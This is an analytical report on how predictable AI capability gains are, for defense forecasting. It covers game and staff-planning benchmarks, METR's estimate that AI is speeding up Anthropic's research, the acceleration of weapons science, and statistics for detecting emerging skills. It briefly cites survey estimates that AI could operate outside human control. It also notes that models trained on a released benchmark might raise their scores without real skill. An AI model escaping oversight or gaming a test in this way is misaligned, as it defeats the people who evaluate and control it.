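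An S-shaped curve through the March and July scores gives 60 to 68 percent for 3 September, depending on the day in March it starts from, which is close to Astra's 62.7 percent. But the curve rests on two points, and nobody could have drawn it in May, when the best scores had been near half a percent for two months. For May, the curve gives about 2 percent or higher, well above GPT-5.5's actual score. Effort settings also complicate the comparison, because ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort, and Astra scored 54.8 percent at that setting.

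The flat scores hid some signs of ability. In May, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and found that models often noticed what an action did, such as rotating an object, but failed to turn this into a rule for winning. Others mistook a game for Tetris or Breakout, or won the first level with a wrong theory that failed on the second. ARC Prize could have turned these observations into a measure of partial progress, but it published them as descriptions, which a forecaster can't extrapolate. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating humans from AI, but with OpenAI's preferred settings, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

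### How much did the harness add?

Those preferred settings also raised Astra's score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after each action and deletes the oldest part of a long history. The provider's adapter harness keeps the reasoning and summarizes the history. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to none, compared with 17.5 to 62.7 percent in the standard harness, depending on the effort setting.

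OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the model could keep its reasoning and summaries. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but *When the harness decides success* (2026) reports a similar effect in a separate experiment on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Summarizing old turns instead of deleting them and telling the model to take notes were enough for it to score 63 points on the games tested, compared with 72 for the full adapter.

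Results from more elaborate harnesses suggest that some of the skill existed while the official scores were still flat. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness in which the model builds and runs a simulation of each game. With it, GPT-5.5 scored 50.2 percent on the public games, compared with its official score of 0.43 percent on the private ones. But the public games are easier, and harness designers can study them first. A harness designed around known games may not help on others. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one custom harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. GPT-5.5's ability on unfamiliar games was therefore probably well above its official score and well below 50 percent.

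The harness can't explain the whole rise, because Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent in the same harness. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison used Astra's score with the adapter, 99.9 percent, and Sol's score without it, 7.8 percent. A forecaster who put those two scores on one graph would have greatly overstated the pace of improvement.

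The rise may also come more from better perception than from better planning. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game as a grid of numbers, and it used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. Given a picture, it took 12 to 24 actions. On a harder level, it failed with pictures alone but needed 6 actions once it had a written explanation of the objects and rules. Banwait concludes that perception, not planning, holds models back. This was a single trial, and *ARC-AGI-3* argues the opposite, because models can succeed with the number grids when someone supplies a good strategy. Either way, the score combines exploring, understanding and planning, so a rise doesn't show which of them improved.

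### Judging a course of action

A course of action is a broad option for carrying out a mission, which a staff drafts and compares with others before the commander chooses. *COA-GPT* (2024) describes a system that uses language models to draft such options within seconds. Its developers tested it in a militarized version of the video game StarCraft II, compared it with a human expert and systems trained by reinforcement learning, and judged the plans by the outcome of the simulated fighting. The plans can therefore be checked, but only against the game's rules and simulated enemy. A later model's better results might reflect skill at StarCraft rather than at military planning.

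According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, research on language models in military decisions has focused more on how they behave, for instance whether they escalate a crisis or act differently from human experts, than on how competent they are. A count of escalations in a wargame doesn't show whether a model's plans are any good, so it can't be used to track the trend in planning skill.

*MA-Bench*, which the company Scale AI published in October 2026, does measure competence. It covers mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before it drafts any course of action. Models read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and write a brief of up to 3,000 words. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for the ten scenarios, and the score subtracts listed mistakes from requirements met:

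$$S = \frac{\text{weight of requirements met} - \text{weight of mistakes made}}{\text{total weight of requirements}}$$

The AI model GPT-5.6 does the grading. Four trained military planners checked a sample of 190 of its verdicts. The model agreed with the planners' majority view on 78 percent of the 164 verdicts that had one. The planners split two against two on the other 26. Overall agreement among the planners was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No planner wrote a brief for comparison, so nobody knows what a competent human staff would score.

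The best of twenty models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the main group of models, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements stated outright in a document but only 33 percent of those that required inference. The models did worst at identifying what the commander still needed to know before deciding. Most failures were omissions, which are easy to miss in a fluent brief.

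Three of the models come from successive OpenAI generations, released over about six months, and ARC Prize tested the same three:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | MA-Bench items right | MA-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.370 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 51.2% | 0.460 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 53.4% | 0.485 |

From Sol to Astra, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose eightfold while mission analysis barely improved. A forecaster who used progress on games to predict progress in staff work would have been badly wrong. The three MA-Bench scores are also only weak evidence of a trend, because their margins of error overlap. Still, all three models faced the same scenarios, so some improvement from GPT-5.4 to Astra is likely. The word limit accounts for part of that improvement. Without the limit, GPT-5.4 gained more than Astra did, which narrowed the gap from 0.115 to 0.070.

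How smoothly these scores rise also depends on the metric. Each scenario has about 48 requirements that the experts rated critically important, and the models met 57 percent of them on average. If a brief had to meet all of them to pass, every model would almost certainly score zero, and the table would no longer show steady gains.

Slow progress on MA-Bench could end as abruptly as it did on PlanBench. More reasoning effort made little difference to MA-Bench scores, which suggests that current training doesn't teach this skill well. But developers have begun to use experts' checklists for reinforcement learning in fields where no program can check the answer, and they could do the same for staff work. Scale AI has released all of MA-Bench's scenarios and grading items, so future models may also be trained on the test itself, which could raise their scores without improving their judgment.

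## Can research skill be forecast from its trend?

The trend in research skill is a reasonable guide to what models will do next on tasks that a computer can check. It predicts later progress poorly, because AI now speeds up the research that improves AI, and most past rates of progress were measured before AI helped much. Hardly anyone has measured AI's effect on research in the sciences behind weapons.

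### Faster science and better weapons

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists some fields where a discovery could upset the military balance, including coatings that hide aircraft and ships from radar, sensors that find submarines without using sound, mathematics that breaks codes, and batteries that keep drones running longer.

The paper considers a scenario in which, by 2030, AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace. The US Navy plans to keep its new Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles, until late in this century. Before the last of the twelve boats first deployed, sensing would be about fifty years ahead of the level expected when the class retires.

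The paper assumes the factor of ten rather than deriving it from a trend, and it says it avoids predictions about timing. OpenAI also has an interest here, since it sells the models and the paper argues that governments need AI companies' help to prepare.

A general gain in research speed is also different from a gain in one weapon. If research takes up a fraction $f$ of a weapons program and AI makes that part $s$ times faster, the whole program speeds up by

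$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If a program spends three years on research and seven on building and testing, doing the research ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 years to 7.3. The weapon arrives only about 1.4 times as fast. Gains can also be uneven across fields. Science as a whole could speed up a lot without any advance in undersea sensing, or a single discovery could expose submarines while most fields did not speed up.

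The slow pace of building weapons doesn't protect a country if a discovery helps its adversaries. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) says defense planning relies on two clocks, one for a country's own weapons programs and one for the science that gives its adversaries their options. AI could speed up the second clock much more than the first. On the first clock, construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Generous and Cook work at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Jason Pruet is an author of both papers, so the two are not independent opinions.

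### Three trends that broke

Generous and colleagues consider what an analyst in 2010 or 2015 would have forecast by extending the trend in three sciences. In a long-running contest to predict protein shapes, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2016, or 0.8 percentage points a year. At that rate, the field would have taken until the 2070s to match AlphaFold, the AI system that predicted structures nearly as well as laboratory measurements.

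FourCastNet reports that its AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation. That speedup is between 15 and 16 doublings, so at one doubling every 18 months, faster hardware alone would have taken until 2045 to match it. In materials science, researchers had been finding about 2,500 new stable compounds a year. AI added nearly 400,000, which is 160 years' worth at that rate.

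All three trends broke because a new method replaced the old one, much as OpenAI's first reasoning model broke the slow trend in planning scores. A forecaster in 2015 could have allowed for such a change but had no good way to predict when it would come. The paper's examples are also successes chosen after the fact, so they don't show how often a trend in science breaks. A tank designer would still have to find out which of the 400,000 listed compounds can be made cheaply and will stop a shell.

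### Problems that are cheap to check

Los Alamos's best argument concerns problems where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Generous and colleagues give as examples shaped charges (explosives that focus their blast), number theory for breaking codes, and ways to identify undersea vehicles. They imagine six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who together produce one promising idea a year for factoring large numbers, at a cost of about $1.4 million. Much of the world's encryption relies on this factoring being difficult. They estimate that AI agents can generate and test a thousand new factoring algorithms for a few hundred dollars.

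At $300 per thousand, an AI idea costs 30 cents, so the agents are worth using even if each idea is a few million times less likely to work than the mathematicians'. The paper doesn't claim that any of the thousand algorithms was an improvement. But a million tries would cost only about $300,000, and that many tries can make up for very poor odds on each one:

| Chance per try | Chance of a breakthrough in a million tries |
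|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | almost 100% |

On a benchmark of a thousand such problems, the score would almost certainly be zero in all four rows. A model could therefore improve steadily from the top row to the bottom without any visible trend, and the first sign of progress would come when it broke a code. The same problem arises with other scores too small to detect, but the stakes are much higher here.

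As with repeated cyberattacks, these odds are too high if the tries fail for a shared reason. They also apply to only part of military science. A chemist has to make and burn a new propellant, and a navy has to test a new sensor at sea, so each failed try costs far more than 30 cents.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

The best measurements of research skill come from AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is easier than finding one, and the score can't rise any further.

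In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of its own research that rose even more steeply. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the measure grades tasks on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The share of work that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
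| AL5 | Works with no human involved | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Does less, or nothing | Less than 10% |

"Leads" is a cut on a graded scale, so a smooth shift in the grades can produce a steep rise above it. Suppose that the degree of automation across tasks follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of work above a cut at $c$ is then

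$$\text{share} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under the standard bell curve up to that value. Going from 1 to 26 percent takes a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations. The table below spreads that shift evenly over the six months and then continues it. It sets the AL3 cut so that exactly 90 percent of the work lies above it in August.

| Month | AL4 or above | AL3 or above |
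|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 1% | 34% |
| April | 4% | 56% |
| June | 11% | 76% |
| August | 26% | 90% |
| October | 47% | 97% |
| December | 68% | 99% |

Both columns describe the same steady shift, although the AL4 share seems to take off while the AL3 share seems to level off. A forecaster who extended the AL4 share in a straight line would expect 43 percent in December instead of 68. The bell curve is an assumption, but the real February share at AL3 would test it. If that share was already 80 percent, for example, something more specific than a general shift moved work from "collaborates" to "leads".

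The distinction still matters, because a researcher who only supervises can run more projects than one who directs every step. But the grades are rough. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based them on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. The index also doesn't measure results, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work without the company's models getting better any sooner.

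### How much faster is the research?

For a long time, Anthropic said that AI had not doubled the speed of its research. In August 2026, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with a private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Reporting only whether the factor is above or below two is another all-or-nothing score, and it made a large acceleration sound like a negative result.

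Between August and October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range for this ratio as 1.3 to 3.

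The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and the effects of the causes add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate, so Anthropic's August statement and METR's finding could both be right.

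Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it treats the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. A defense forecaster should take the 1.4 figure seriously, since an adversary will use the best models available, whoever made them. But METR had inside access only to Anthropic for this study, and other companies' unreleased models could change the comparison. METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

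Other estimates are very different, largely because they measure different things. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, infers from this that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimates a smaller gain in the speed of research engineering.

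| What someone measured or estimated | Gain |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity, October 2026 | about 12 times |
| Code merged per day at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Output per researcher, inferred by Kwa from the code | more than 2 times |
| Pace of model improvement at Anthropic, METR | about 2 times |
| Speed of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, early 2026 | about 1.6 times |

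The staff estimates come partly from informal Slack polls, and METR treats them as very weak evidence. A person who writes code twelve times faster may still wait days for a training run. METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in its May review of Anthropic's case that automated research posed little risk. It objected to the size and framing of the staff survey behind that case, and said the company had neglected the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it fully.

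It is also unclear from the public record whether progress jumped once or accelerated. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that, looking only at released models, one can argue that progress jumped at Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at the same rate. With unreleased models included, the points look more like a steeper line. The two readings give different forecasts because only a steeper line implies that later progress will also be faster.

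Outsiders can't check METR's choice between them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgment. Anthropic's motives are also mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look fast, while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

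### What forecasters expected

Most forecasters seem to have expected less. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Earlier in the year, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

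Greenblatt's forecast looks far too low against METR's main estimate. It is closer to the estimate of 1.4 that includes other companies, and the top of the forecast's range meets the bottom of METR's. So forecasters probably underestimated the change, but the measurement is too uncertain to say by how much. Official figures also rose within weeks. A system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 by adding newer models. Part of that increase comes from new data about the same year, so it doesn't mean progress sped up by a quarter in six weeks.

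Pruet and colleagues draw a bolder rule from the history of deep learning, that it will solve any problem where success can be measured, given enough computing power and data. The record gives this some support, but the rule is hard to disprove because anyone can blame a failure on too little computing power. It also doesn't predict when a problem will be solved.

### When past rates stop being a guide

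If AI speeds up AI research, a forecast that extends the past rate will be too low even when every curve is smooth. Let $x$ be progress since some starting date, measured in years at the old pace, and suppose that each such year of progress makes research faster by a fraction $k$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 1 + kx \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad x(t) = \frac{e^{kt} - 1}{k}$$

With no feedback, $k$ is zero and progress is a straight line. The table compares that with two invented values of $k$.

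| Calendar years | No feedback | $k = 0.2$ | $k = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

After one year, the three cases differ by less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. After four years, the case with the strongest feedback has produced more than three times as much progress as the case with none. No column shows a sudden jump, so a forecaster who watches only for jumps would not notice the difference until late.

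Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. If each year's worth of progress makes the next one harder by a fraction $m$, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{1 + kx}{1 + mx}$$

When $k$ equals $m$, AI's growing help only offsets the growing difficulty, and the pace stays constant. When $k$ is twice $m$, the pace climbs toward double the old rate and stays there. If $m$ is close to zero, the pace keeps rising. METR's finding that the pace has roughly doubled could therefore reflect either a lasting plateau at the new rate or the early part of a much faster climb.

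There is little evidence about which case is more likely. METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it says that its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study and that it isn't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. Human researchers still direct the work, and McCandlish reads the report as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because one year's acceleration can't show which of the cases above is true.

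Companies can also change the pace on purpose. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* predicts that its figures will shift if developers agree to slow down. A curve fitted to past results can't forecast whether developers will agree to this.

### From AI research to weapons research

AI research is probably the easiest science for AI to speed up. Researchers already understand the tools and can test ideas by running code, and many benchmarks score the results automatically. At least for now, a doubling in AI research is closer to an upper limit for other sciences than to a typical value.

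Undersea sensing has a much longer path from research to use. Pruet and colleagues say their scenario isn't purely speculative, because AI has begun to show promise in the search for higher-temperature superconductors. Superconductors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, and one that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea. But nobody has confirmed a breakthrough, and even after one, engineers would have to manufacture the material, build sensors that work in salt water, and spread them over an ocean. Each step could fail or take years, and faster research would help less with the later ones.

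Experts disagree widely about how AI will affect science in general. Pruet and colleagues quote the head of Microsoft, whose goal is to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, the same factor of ten as in the submarine scenario. They contrast this with a warning from computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that better predictions could slow science if they let researchers keep using flawed theories for longer. Pruet and colleagues conclude that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and "no sound ability to project into the future".

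General progress in AI isn't a safe substitute for those missing measurements. Pruet and colleagues point out that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, which suggests that a general index could stand in for research skill. But the newest models' results on military staff work barely changed while scores on unfamiliar games rose eightfold, which is a reason not to rely on such an index. The paper also allows for "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas and ordinary elsewhere, and cites cyber skill as an example. The next such area is most likely to involve problems whose answers are easy to check, such as codebreaking.

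A rival's research would be even harder to follow. METR needed eleven weeks inside a cooperative company to estimate the pace of research there. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the company's public report "overall understates" the acceleration. A state that used AI to find a flaw in an enemy's encryption would publish nothing, and the work could take place entirely inside a data center, with no test range for a satellite to photograph.

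## What does each reading imply for a defense forecast?

A defense forecast depends more on whether analysts can measure progress before the first success, and on how often they test, than on which reading of emergence is correct. Even if the reported jumps are metric artifacts, a skill can become useful very suddenly, so that reading isn't enough to reassure a planner. The other reading, that some abilities really do appear abruptly, isn't enough to alarm one either, because it doesn't by itself make a dangerous ability likely soon.

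### The skeptic's argument

Someone who doubts that AI will surprise armed forces could argue as follows:

1. AI in military use has improved step by step.
2. The skills beneath it improve smoothly as models grow.
3. Future systems will therefore bring no sudden change in what armed forces can do.

The nearest published position is probably "gradual takeoff", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes in work for RAND, a US research organization. (Language models drafted most of the text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) People who hold this view expect AI to improve continuously, with visible effects at each stage, but not slowly. By one definition that RAND cites, takeoff is slow if the economy doubles its output in four years before it first does so in one, which would still be extremely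 fast by historical standards.

Military use looks gradual. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 post by Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the history of military AI through milestones such as a Pentagon team for algorithmic warfare in 2017, the AlphaDogfight trials of 2020 and an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell in 2024. But the pace of adoption also depends on purchasing, testing and law. In healthcare, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systems that match human diagnosis in research often need another three to five years before widespread use. If armed forces take as long, a record of fielded systems would look gradual even if the underlying AI skills had improved suddenly.

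Progress that looks steady over decades can be uneven from year to year. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million records of electronic components, such as memory chips. They counted an advance whenever the best products improved by more than about 26 percent from one observed year to the next. Across 29 capabilities, 78 percent of the bursts of advance lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first gain made up 79 percent of the improvement on average. The method favors this result somewhat, since every window starts with a large gain and the best recorded performance can never fall. AI also improves much faster than components do, so a skill that doubles every eight months would pass the 26 percent threshold every year.

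They also found that, in the median case, only about 1.5 percent of products came close to the frontier, so typical products were a poor guide to the best ones. The systems that militaries have fielded may be a similarly poor guide to the best models.

The argument's biggest weakness is the step from smooth skills to no sudden change. Let $x$ be the underlying skill and $U = g(x)$ the useful result. Then

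$$\frac{dU}{dt} = g'(x)\,\frac{dx}{dt}$$

Smooth progress keeps $dx/dt$ steady, but $U$ can still rise sharply wherever $g$ is steep. On a task of 32 equal steps, raising the per-step success rate from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of finishing, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 20. The skeptic must therefore also assume that usefulness rises as gradually as skill. This may be true of summarizing reports, where a partly good summary still helps, but it is false of an attack that fails unless every step works.

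Schaeffer's work on metrics doesn't supply the missing premise, although some readers thought it refuted emergence. CSET reports that the House Science Committee described the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". CSET points out that many all-or-nothing scores matter more in practice than the smooth ones. Sarma and colleagues write that Schaeffer's finding "cuts in multiple directions", because it counts against sudden jumps but fits steady progress driven by scale.

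### Four ways a skill can grow

How much a flat record of failures means depends on how the skill is growing:

| How the skill grows | What a flat record of failures shows | Warning for an outside analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly, with a useful score that can be forecast | The skill is still low | Often a year or more |
| Smoothly underneath, abruptly in the useful score | Very little about the distance to success | Months with partial scores, none without |
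| Abruptly, after a measurable change inside the model | Nothing about the distance | None without access to the training run |
| Abruptly, with no known sign | Nothing about the distance | None until some model succeeds |

The skeptic's conclusion fits only the top row. METR's curve is an example of that case, since a planner who tests models on many tasks of one length should get a couple of years' notice. Even then, the estimated rate can be wrong, as AISI's revised cyber trends show.

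The metric-artifact reading belongs in the second row. On AISI's 32-step cyber range, the average number of steps completed gave about two months' warning of the first finished attack, which counting only finished attacks would have missed. If Schaeffer is right about a skill, scores of zero on it deserve particular distrust because the scoring rule is hiding progress.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied the ability to continue a repeated sequence, which is much like the number task in the Pythia experiments. The ability appears abruptly, but it depends on an attention head that looks back at the previous token, and this head forms first. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their seeds. The attention head passed a set level a median of 975 training steps, or about 15 percent of the run, before the ability appeared. The training loss predicted the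 order in which the models would learn the ability just as well, but with only 50 steps' notice. Howe fixed the rule before testing it on 20 new models, half with a different design and half trained on a different artificial language. The ability arrived within the predicted window in 19 of them.

The sign can also give false alarms. In another artificial language, where looking back one token was useful in itself, the head formed in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning to copy. Requiring a second sign, in the model's behavior, removed all ten false alarms.

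If the same proportions held for a 90-day training run, and the ability arrived at the very end, the developer would have about two weeks' warning. That is a big assumption, because Howe's single-author study covers very small models and a skill whose inner workings researchers already understood. For a skill such as breaking into networks, researchers would first have to find a reliable sign. A ministry studying a rival's closed model couldn't look for one, so the last two rows of the table are the same for that ministry.

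When an ability gives no advance sign, past failures don't show whether it is close or far off. Suppose ten generations of models have all lacked an ability, and each new generation has the same chance of gaining it. At 95 percent confidence, the record is compatible with any chance from zero to 26 percent. GPT-3 failed on Word in Context, and a larger model of the same kind later succeeded. That case shows that a run of failures can end, but not how often this happens.

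A jump in a model's skill also may not increase people's ability to do harm. CSIS compares the resources an actor needs to the rungs of a ladder, and AI can supply only some of them. In one study it cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the physical work. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it isn't evidence about current ones. But for a state that lacks only one rung, a small improvement in a model could be enough to make the harm feasible.

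Even when no one can foresee a jump in ability, everyone except its first victims gets some warning. Downloadable models have recently trailed the closed frontier in cyber skill by four to seven months, so the first success by any model gives other defenders a rough idea of how long they have to prepare.

### What policy bodies say about predictability

Official and policy documents mostly leave all four possibilities open. CSET's explainer concludes that researchers' and policymakers' ability to predict the future of language models is "far from assured". It adds that people can't predict a capability they never thought to measure.

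The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, takes a middle position: "Specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily." It adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are and don't yet know whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. In its example, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. That gain came from a new way of using the models, so it is good evidence that a scaling curve can miss progress but weak evidence that abilities appear suddenly with scale.

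RAND's researchers rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and predictions of specific dates as weak ones. They write that extending past trends "cannot predict discontinuities", whether breakthroughs or plateaus.

National security practitioners expect major change soon but disagree about whether they would notice the danger in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 of them between April and July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), and 87 percent had worked for the US government or still did. Sixty-three percent expected AI resembling artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. In the foreword, retired Air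 Force general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, the institute's head, write that experts can't agree whether a loss of control "would even be visible before it mattered".

The survey measures opinion, and its sample isn't typical of the armed forces. More than 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the work. The spread of the answers is probably more informative than the median, since it suggests that a planner who asks a single expert could get almost any answer.

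### What 50 failures leave open

Suppose that an analyst gives a model 50 tries at a 32-step task and it fails every time. The highest success rate $q$ that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce 50 failures in a row 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-q)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

So the true rate could be almost 6 percent. The table shows what this means for a model that has the same chance of completing each step and stops at its first mistake.

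| Per-step success rate | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing | Chance of 50 failures in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.08% | 96% |
| 0.88 | 7 | 1.7% | 43% |
| 0.915 | 10 | 5.8% | 5% |

All four models could produce the same record of 50 failures, but the average number of steps would distinguish a model that usually fails by the second step from one that gets almost a third of the way. If the per-step success rate rises to 0.98, the chance of finishing becomes 52 percent. To reach that rate, the model in the top row would need to cut its errors 25-fold, while the model in the bottom row would need to cut them to about a quarter. The error rate per step on AISI's range roughly halved between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so two or three improvements of that size would be enough for the model in the bottom row.

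CSET says that evaluations can usually show only "the presence of a capability, not its absence". This matters most to someone defending a network, because an attacker who succeeds 5.8 percent of the time has a slightly better than even chance of getting in with 12 independent tries.

### What better testing costs

Several methods would give earlier warning than a count of successes, at different costs:

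| Method | What it can detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit by milestone | Progress before the first full success | Experts' time to choose and check milestones |
| Repeated tries | Low success rates | Computing |
| Larger test sets | Whether a skill extends beyond a few tasks | Months of expert work |
| Several token budgets | Skill that a tight budget hides | Long, expensive runs |
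| Retests of new checkpoints | Improvement under an unchanged name | Permanent staff and access to the model |
| Ranges with a trigger for revision | A forecast that has gone wrong | Frequent reviews, some of them unnecessary |

Milestones are probably the best value, because they get more information out of runs the analyst has to pay for anyway. But a capable model may find a route that skips them, and if one missing skill blocks progress, the milestone score will stay flat and the analyst won't be able to tell from it when the model will gain that skill.

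Repeated tries are affordable for most tests. The number of straight failures needed to rule out a success rate above some level is about three divided by that level, so ruling out rates above 1 percent takes about 300 tries, and above 0.1 percent about 3,000. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on AISI's hardest cyber range cost $429. At that price, 50 tries would cost about $21,000, 300 about $129,000 and 3,000 about $1.3 million, though failed runs may cost more or less. But repeated tries at one task can't show how a model would do on others, and new tasks take much longer to arrange than new runs. AISI spent five months building that range.

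An analyst can get results for every token budget up to a chosen maximum by running the model once at that maximum and recording how many tokens it had used when it succeeded. The results hold as long as information about the limit doesn't change how the model works. The long run still takes a lot of compute; AISI's larger cap was 20 times its usual one.

Retests matter because a model can improve while keeping the same name, as Mythos Preview did. CSIS recommends that agencies buying frontier systems require regular evaluations and a reassessment whenever a model's performance changes materially.

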